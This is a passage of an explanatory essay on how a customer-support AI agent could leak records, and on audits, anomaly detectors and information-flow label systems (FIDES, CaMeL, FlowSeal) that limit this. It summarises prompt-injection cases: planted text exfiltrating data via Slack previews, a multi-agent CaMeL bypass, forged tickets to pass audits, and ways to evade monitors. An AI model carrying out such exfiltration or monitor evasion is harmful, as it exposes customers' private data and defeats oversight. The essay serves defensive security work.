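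Even if copying the whole table would take 500 days, a thief can do harm with part of it. One agent at the daily limit of 400 takes 2,000 customers' data in a five-day week. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that a support worker sometimes photographed 200 customer accounts in a day and had data on more than 10,000 customers on their phone. At 200 a day, collecting 10,000 takes 50 days, and a daily cap of 400 would never have been reached. TaskUs, the contractor that employed the worker, says the allegations have no merit.

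### Looking for a reason behind each read

Reading the records of 20 customers with open tickets counts the same toward a volume limit as reading the records of 20 customers picked at random. An audit can tell the two apart by looking for something that explains each read, such as an open ticket.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) developed this idea for hospitals, where precise permissions are hard to maintain because, for example, medical students change departments as often as weekly. Hospitals often keep logs instead and hope to find misuse later. The study's log, from the University of Michigan Health System, recorded about 4.5 million accesses in one week.

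Fabbri and LeFevre reasoned that the hospital's other records usually show why someone opened a file. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if something connects that doctor to Dr Dave. An explanation is therefore a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the person who opened the record.

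Software can find the useful kinds of chain automatically. It starts from the patient and adds one link at a time. After each step, it counts the accesses the chain could still explain and drops the chain if the share falls below 1 per cent. Dropping it is safe because a longer chain can never explain more accesses than the shorter one it grew from. An administrator then reviews the chains that reach a member of staff.

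The hospital recorded appointments only with doctors, so appointments alone did not explain why nurses opened patients' records. Fabbri and LeFevre grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records, so that an appointment with one member of a group could explain an access by another. One group matched the cancer centre. Another, for psychiatric care, included the medical students who were working there that week.

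With these groups, the method explained over 94 per cent of accesses. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most accesses were repeats, and the method accepts an earlier access by the same person as an explanation. If someone snooped once, the method would treat their later snooping as explained.

First accesses are a better test. Appointments, visits and documents involving the same doctor explained only about 11 per cent of them. Longer chains, which also drew on the groups and on records of laboratory tests, medication and scans, explained 73 per cent.

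Longer chains also explain accesses they shouldn't. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses that paired staff and patients at random. With one set of groups, about 93 per cent of the explained accesses were real. Adding the laboratory, medication and scan records lowered that to 66 per cent. Real snooping may be harder to catch than random accesses, since people are often curious about patients in their own department.

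If the 94 per cent success rate held all week, about 270,000 accesses would still have no explanation. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations, to shorten the list that a compliance officer has to review by hand.

### The same audit on a support desk

A support desk suits this method better than a hospital does, because most reads should have the same explanation. The customer has a ticket, and somebody assigned that ticket to the agent before the read. The company could find the explained reads with a query like this:

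```sql
SELECT DISTINCT log.id
FROM log, tickets
WHERE log.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
  AND log.agent_id = tickets.assigned_agent
  AND log.time >= tickets.assigned_at
  AND (tickets.closed_at IS NULL
       OR log.time <= tickets.closed_at)
```

All three of session A's reads pass the audit. In session B, the only reads that pass are those of customers whose tickets the agent was handling at the time, so almost all of the copying is unexplained. Slow copying also fails the audit. A thief who reads 20 customers' records per session stays under the cap, but the audit lists every one of those customers who has no ticket.

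The company would need a second rule for legitimate exceptions, such as a disputed charge that belongs to customer 4712's order. It should leave out the hospital's rule about repeat reads, because an agent that has read a record once without a reason could then read it again unnoticed.

If the agent can open tickets, planted text could get it to open one for each customer before reading that customer's record. The audit should therefore count only tickets that came from a customer or an employee.

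A company could run the same query before each read and refuse any read for which it finds no explanation. This would prevent the loss instead of reporting it, but it would also block legitimate reads that the query can't explain. A support desk can be stricter than a hospital because a wrong refusal there usually delays an answer, whereas in a hospital it can harm a patient.

### Why most alarms are false

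Anomaly detection software learns what sessions normally look like and flags those that differ, so it doesn't need a list of good reasons for opening a record. It might flag an agent that reads at odd hours or opens unusual combinations of records. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data Exchange* (2026), a review of such methods for health records, describes one from 2014 that compared each person's accesses with those of similar users. That method was promising, but it relied on one hospital's past data and ignored the time of day.

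Thefts are rare, and that makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are thefts, and the detector catches 99 per cent of thefts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sessions:

```
alarms from thefts           =     10 × 0.99 =   9.9
alarms from honest sessions  = 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) = about 1 per cent
```

About 1,000 false alarms accompany the 10 true ones. People tend to expect a much better result from a detector that is 99 per cent accurate, because they overlook how few thefts there are to find. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed how much this matters for computer security. Catching more thefts hardly helps, whereas flagging fewer honest sessions helps a great deal:

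| Thefts caught | Honest sessions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

At 3,000 sessions a day, the support company reaches 100,000 in about 33 days, so the original detector would raise about 30 alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, one person could check them all in five hours, but would find a real theft only about once every three days. Axelsson doubted that people would stay alert under such conditions. Studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose trust in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

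The ticket audit can improve these odds. Suppose it explains 94 per cent of honest sessions and none of the thefts. The detector then examines only about 6,000 honest sessions and the 10 thefts. It raises about 60 false alarms, so one alarm in seven is real. This estimate is optimistic, because unexplained honest sessions are probably more unusual than average and more likely to trigger the detector.

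Axelsson warns that an attacker may also teach a detector that learns from past activity to accept the attack as normal. For example, an agent that reads a few more customer records each week might never differ enough from the previous week to be flagged.

### When theft is loud, and what it costs

False alarms are mostly not a problem for session B. If an ordinary ticket never needs more than 20 customers' data, an alarm set at 1,000 customers per session will almost never go off for a legitimate session. The exceptions are large jobs such as a database move, which the company can register in advance. Other signs can confirm the alarm. Datadog recommends watching for a sudden rise in reads across many types of record, which was one of the signs of the Klue theft.

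An alarm that is easy to trust may still come too late. When session B copies 200 records every 1.8 seconds, it passes 1,000 customers on its sixth call, after about 11 seconds. What the company loses then depends on the response:

- If software ends the session at once, the agent has read 1,200 records.
- If a person ends it ten minutes later, the agent has read about 68,000.
- If nobody looks for half an hour, the agent has read the whole table.

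Real thefts can go faster. In the Klue theft, the fastest burst that ReliaQuest's *Threat Spotlight* describes averaged about one query every 0.9 seconds. At that rate, with 2,000 records in every reply, copying 200,000 records would take 90 seconds. Klue noticed unusual network connections, according to Datadog, and a WorkOS employee noticed heavy use of a connected system, but in both cases the thieves had already taken data.

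A cap that the gateway checks before the server replies exposes fewer customer records than any alarm. If the limit is 20 customers, the gateway refuses session B's first request, which is for a page of 200. An agent that reads one customer at a time can still get 20 customers' records before the gateway stops it.

An agent can steal customer data without making any extra reads. Suppose it handles its usual 300 tickets a day and sends a copy of each customer's data to an outside address. It stays under every cap, every read matches a real ticket, and its read pattern looks the same as before the copying began. If each ticket comes from a different customer, ten such agents would copy all 200,000 records in 67 days.

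## Can data be read for the task and still be kept from leaving?

An agent that copies each customer's data to an outside address while working through its ordinary tickets doesn't read anything unusual, but a company can still catch it by checking what it sends. Software can record who may receive each piece of data, keep that record attached to the data while the agent works, and block any message that would send the data to someone else. In tests, such checks have stopped almost every attack, but they have also blocked a good deal of legitimate work. They also don't control what an authorized recipient later does with the data.

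### Privacy as a question of where data goes

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. Patients who tell a doctor about an illness expect the doctor to tell a specialist, but not their employer. Nissenbaum called this idea contextual integrity. It describes each movement of information, or flow, by five things:

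- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with the subject's consent

A change in any of them can make a proper flow improper. For example, the support agent may send customer 4711's charges to customer 4711, but not to customer 4712. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) treats purpose-based access control as an instance of this broader idea.

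Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned the idea into formal logic in 2006. Their rule has two kinds of norm, which work roughly like this:

```
allow a message   if, for each piece of information in it,
                     at least one permitting norm covers the flow and
                     the flow meets every restricting norm that applies
```

The norms can refer to earlier and later events. For example, a norm might require a parent's consent before a website passes on a child's details. Barth and colleagues used the logic to express parts of HIPAA and two other American privacy laws.

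On this view, session B does its harm when the records reach someone who shouldn't have them. A read can itself deliver records to the wrong person. When the curious employee looks up customer 4711, the employee is the improper recipient, although nothing leaves the company. An agent's reads also pass data to whichever company runs its language model. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, therefore argue that giving a model more personal data than a question requires is a harm even if the model never reveals it.

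### The lethal trifecta

Data can be stolen through an agent that has access to private data, reads text from a possible attacker, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three. A support agent can't follow that advice because it needs customer records, reads tickets written by customers, and has to send answers.

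An agent can leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click, so blocking the obvious ways out is not enough. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text got an agent to put private data into a web address and post it on Slack. Slack automatically fetched the address to build a preview, which delivered the data to the attacker. In another case, a Salesforce agent was allowed to send data to a list of approved web domains, including one whose registration had lapsed and which cost $5 to buy.

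Willison is suspicious of filters that look for malicious text, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks would count as a failure in web security.

### How labels follow the data

Information flow control doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Microsoft's version for agents is called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

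1. When a tool returns data, software attaches two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. An email's permitted readers might be its sender and recipients.
2. When the agent produces something new from several pieces of data, the result inherits their labels. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If any source is untrusted, so is the result.
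3. Before a tool call that sends data, ordinary code compares the labels with the recipients. It can require that every recipient be a permitted reader, that the decision to send came from trusted text, or both.

The second step causes trouble with language models because software can't determine which parts of the input a model used, so it has to assume the model used all of it. After a model reads one untrusted email, the software must treat all the model's later output as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

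FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the work. It stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the data and write a summary. The summary goes into another variable, which inherits the data's labels. The planning model can then send the summary without reading it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before any outside data arrives. The program might fetch a document, have the second model summarise it, and email the summary to a named colleague. Text planted in the document can't make the program send another email, though it can still distort the summary.

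An attacker could still change the values in a permitted step, such as the recipient's address if the program takes it from the document. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore also tracks where every value came from and checks its policies when the program calls a tool.

### A labelled reply to ticket 8123

Suppose the support agent reads customer 4711's charges, finds that the second payment may belong to customer 4712's order, and gets permission to read customer 4712's charges too. The labels would be:

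```
charges of customer 4711       readers: support desk, customer 4711
charges of customer 4712       readers: support desk, customer 4712
text drawn from both           readers: support desk
```

The check before sending is:

```
send(recipients, text) = allow   if every recipient is a reader of the text
                         refuse  otherwise
```

| Text drawn from | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
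| Customer 4711's charges | Customer 4711 | Allowed |
| Both customers' charges | Customer 4711 | Refused |
| Both customers' charges | The employee on the support desk | Allowed |
| Customer 4711's charges | An unknown outside address | Refused |
| All 200,000 records | Customer 4711 | Refused |

The reply to customer 4711 may therefore contain only data that customer 4711 may read. The software blocks a reply that mixes in other data, even though the company allowed both reads. It also stops an agent from copying each ticket's data to an outside address, provided that all outgoing messages pass through the check.

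If one model reads both customers' charges and then writes the reply, the software must block the reply even if it mentions only customer 4711. The company could avoid this by having a separate model write the reply from customer 4711's data alone. But the correct answer may be that the second payment was for another customer's order. That fact comes from customer 4712's record, so someone has to decide whether to release it.

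*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that comes close to this example. FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner and the people authorised to receive it, and anyone receiving a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. If the agent tries to write to someone without authorisation, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

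Shim and colleagues tested a defence called FlowSeal against people who coax an agent into revealing secrets without planting instructions that take over its plan. In one attack, someone gives the agent a list of true and invented facts about a person and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the remaining entries reveal which facts are true. Across the main tests, FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the sensitive items. Agents completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9 per cent with the best of the other defences.

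### How much work do the checks block?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 planted instructions. With the checks on, none succeeded, after the researchers had set aside a few cases that they considered harmless or misjudged. The cost shows in the share of tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
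|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the lost work in three of the four settings. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid.

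CaMeL's first evaluation recorded two successful attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that neither was an ordinary failure of CaMeL's labels. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a document that the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as an attack.

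Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without its policy checks and 18 with them. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. *The Devil in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly written attacks. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, but completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to screen incoming text, let 7.5 per cent of attacks through and completed 90 per cent of the tasks. A company that loses little from an occasional leak might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but an attacker who can open unlimited tickets can keep trying.

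In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Microsoft's Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say they think such comparisons are unfair to label checks, because real agents without these checks usually ask a person before doing anything important. They therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and their new agent, Prudentia, 59.1 per cent. Prudentia is given the labels and policies in advance, so it can plan around them. The comparison assumes that people who are asked will stop every attack, which most of Anthropic's testers did not do.

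Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents, each protected by CaMeL, whose task was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents handled the text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email.

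Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. They turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go and tested only whether planted text could change an agent's steps. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent on its own, and none with the separate channels. In a second set of tests, protecting each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, so better models may reduce the loss. The separate channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

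### Returning less than the record

A tool can return an answer instead of the records behind it, which leaves the agent with less to leak. Kodathala and colleagues built AskWearables to do this for data from fitness watches:

1. The agent asks a question in plain language.
2. A planning model turns the question into a query. It never sees the stored data.
3. Ordinary code checks the query against a permission that fixes the agent's purpose, the types of data and the period. The agent can't change the purpose by stating another one.
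4. Tested code computes the answer and returns it in the least detailed form that will do.

A system can share data at four levels of detail: whether a condition holds, a rough comparison with the person's usual values, exact values, and the raw data. A scheduling assistant might learn that someone slept less than usual, but not how many hours they slept.

An agent given the whole record received a median of 11,630 characters of health data per question, compared with 934 through AskWearables. In tests that tempted agents to reveal private figures, they did so in 55 per cent of runs with the whole record, 23.7 per cent with unrestricted tools, and 0.3 per cent with AskWearables. The 0.3 per cent is one run out of 300, in which the model made up a number. No real figure counted by the test could have leaked in that run, because the permissions withheld them all. The three most advanced models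 leaked at most once in 20 runs under any design.

Agents also answered more of the researchers' own questions correctly with AskWearables (97 per cent) than with the whole record (83 per cent). The gap falls from 14 percentage points to about 7 after excluding runs in which a model with the whole record hit its output limit before answering, and a trend question whose reference answer matches AskWearables' own rule. In an outside set of 4,000 questions, more than half needed calculations that AskWearables doesn't offer. On the questions it could answer, accuracy was 50 per cent with AskWearables, compared with 56 per cent with the whole record.

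The support company could build a tool that reports whether a payment belongs to another customer's order without ever sending the agent customer 4712's charges. This works for common complaints but is less useful for an unusual one that needs a calculation nobody has written yet. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent first gets a short written answer and receives the underlying files only if their owner approves.

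### Who will see the answer?

An ordinary permission check tests the rights of the person or program reading the data. Kolhe gives the example of a finance chief who connects an agent to a shared Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent looks up the answer with the chief's access and posts executives' salaries to the whole channel.

Kolhe's solution is to give the agent access only to what every member of the channel may see. FIDES computes the same overlap of permitted readers, but Kolhe applies it before the read, so the agent never fetches the salaries. Kolhe works in this area at Okta, which sells access-control software, and reports no test of the method.

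A check before the read is safer, but it can be too strict for a support desk. Suppose the agent needs internal fraud notes to decide whether customer 4711 should get a refund. If the agent can read only what the customer is allowed to see, it can't use those notes and can't decide properly. Checking the reply instead lets the agent read the notes but not quote them. The company also has to know who will receive the reply. Someone who joins the Slack channel next week may be able to read this week's answer.

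### When may a label be dropped?

Strict labels would prevent the agent from telling customer 4711 that the second payment was for someone else's order. Customer 4711 needs to know this, and it reveals almost nothing about customer 4712. Removing a restriction in such a case is called declassification.

FIDES can base the decision on the size of the answer. The company might let the second model answer only yes or no when asked whether the payment belongs to another order. One such answer reveals little, so a policy could let it out. But a long series of them can reveal an exact balance, so the company would also have to limit the number of questions.

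Other systems rely on a model's judgment. One is FlowSeal, and Shim and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee fails whenever the model wrongly answers "safe". *GIF* (2026) first estimates which labelled text influenced an output, then uses a language model to decide whether to allow that output, because a request may legitimately need private information. Kolluri and colleagues let users declare untrusted text trustworthy, but decided against letting them remove confidentiality labels in the same way. They prefer to ask the user about each message, because whether a release is proper depends so much on the situation. An employee on a busy support desk would then see more prompts, which people tend to approve without reading.

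### Leaks that labels miss

An agent's actions can reveal data that its messages leave out. If it refuses customer 4711 a refund because of the fraud notes, the customer may guess that such notes exist. FIDES deliberately doesn't track this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking it would in practice forbid almost any visible action once the agent had read something confidential.

Errors in the tracking software can also let data out. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL restarts a program after its policy check blocks it, but does not track the restart. An attacker who can observe whether each attempt was blocked could extract a secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) add that information can persist in an agent's memory from one session to the next. If the agent saves a note about customer 4712 without its label, it could include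 that note in a reply to another customer the next week.

The labels also have to be right. If customer 4711 pastes a neighbour's bank details into ticket 8123, software that labels data by ticket will treat those details as customer 4711's own. And a list of permitted readers doesn't catch every improper flow. In the test by Dong and colleagues, the agent put a customer's age and income into a call it was supposed to make. To stop that, the company would have to label each type of data with the services that may receive it, as well as labelling each record with its owner.

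The checks can't control what happens to data after it reaches someone on the list of permitted readers. An employee who exports the customer table for a real audit and the auditor are both permitted readers. Either can photograph the screen or copy the file to a private computer, where the company's software doesn't run.
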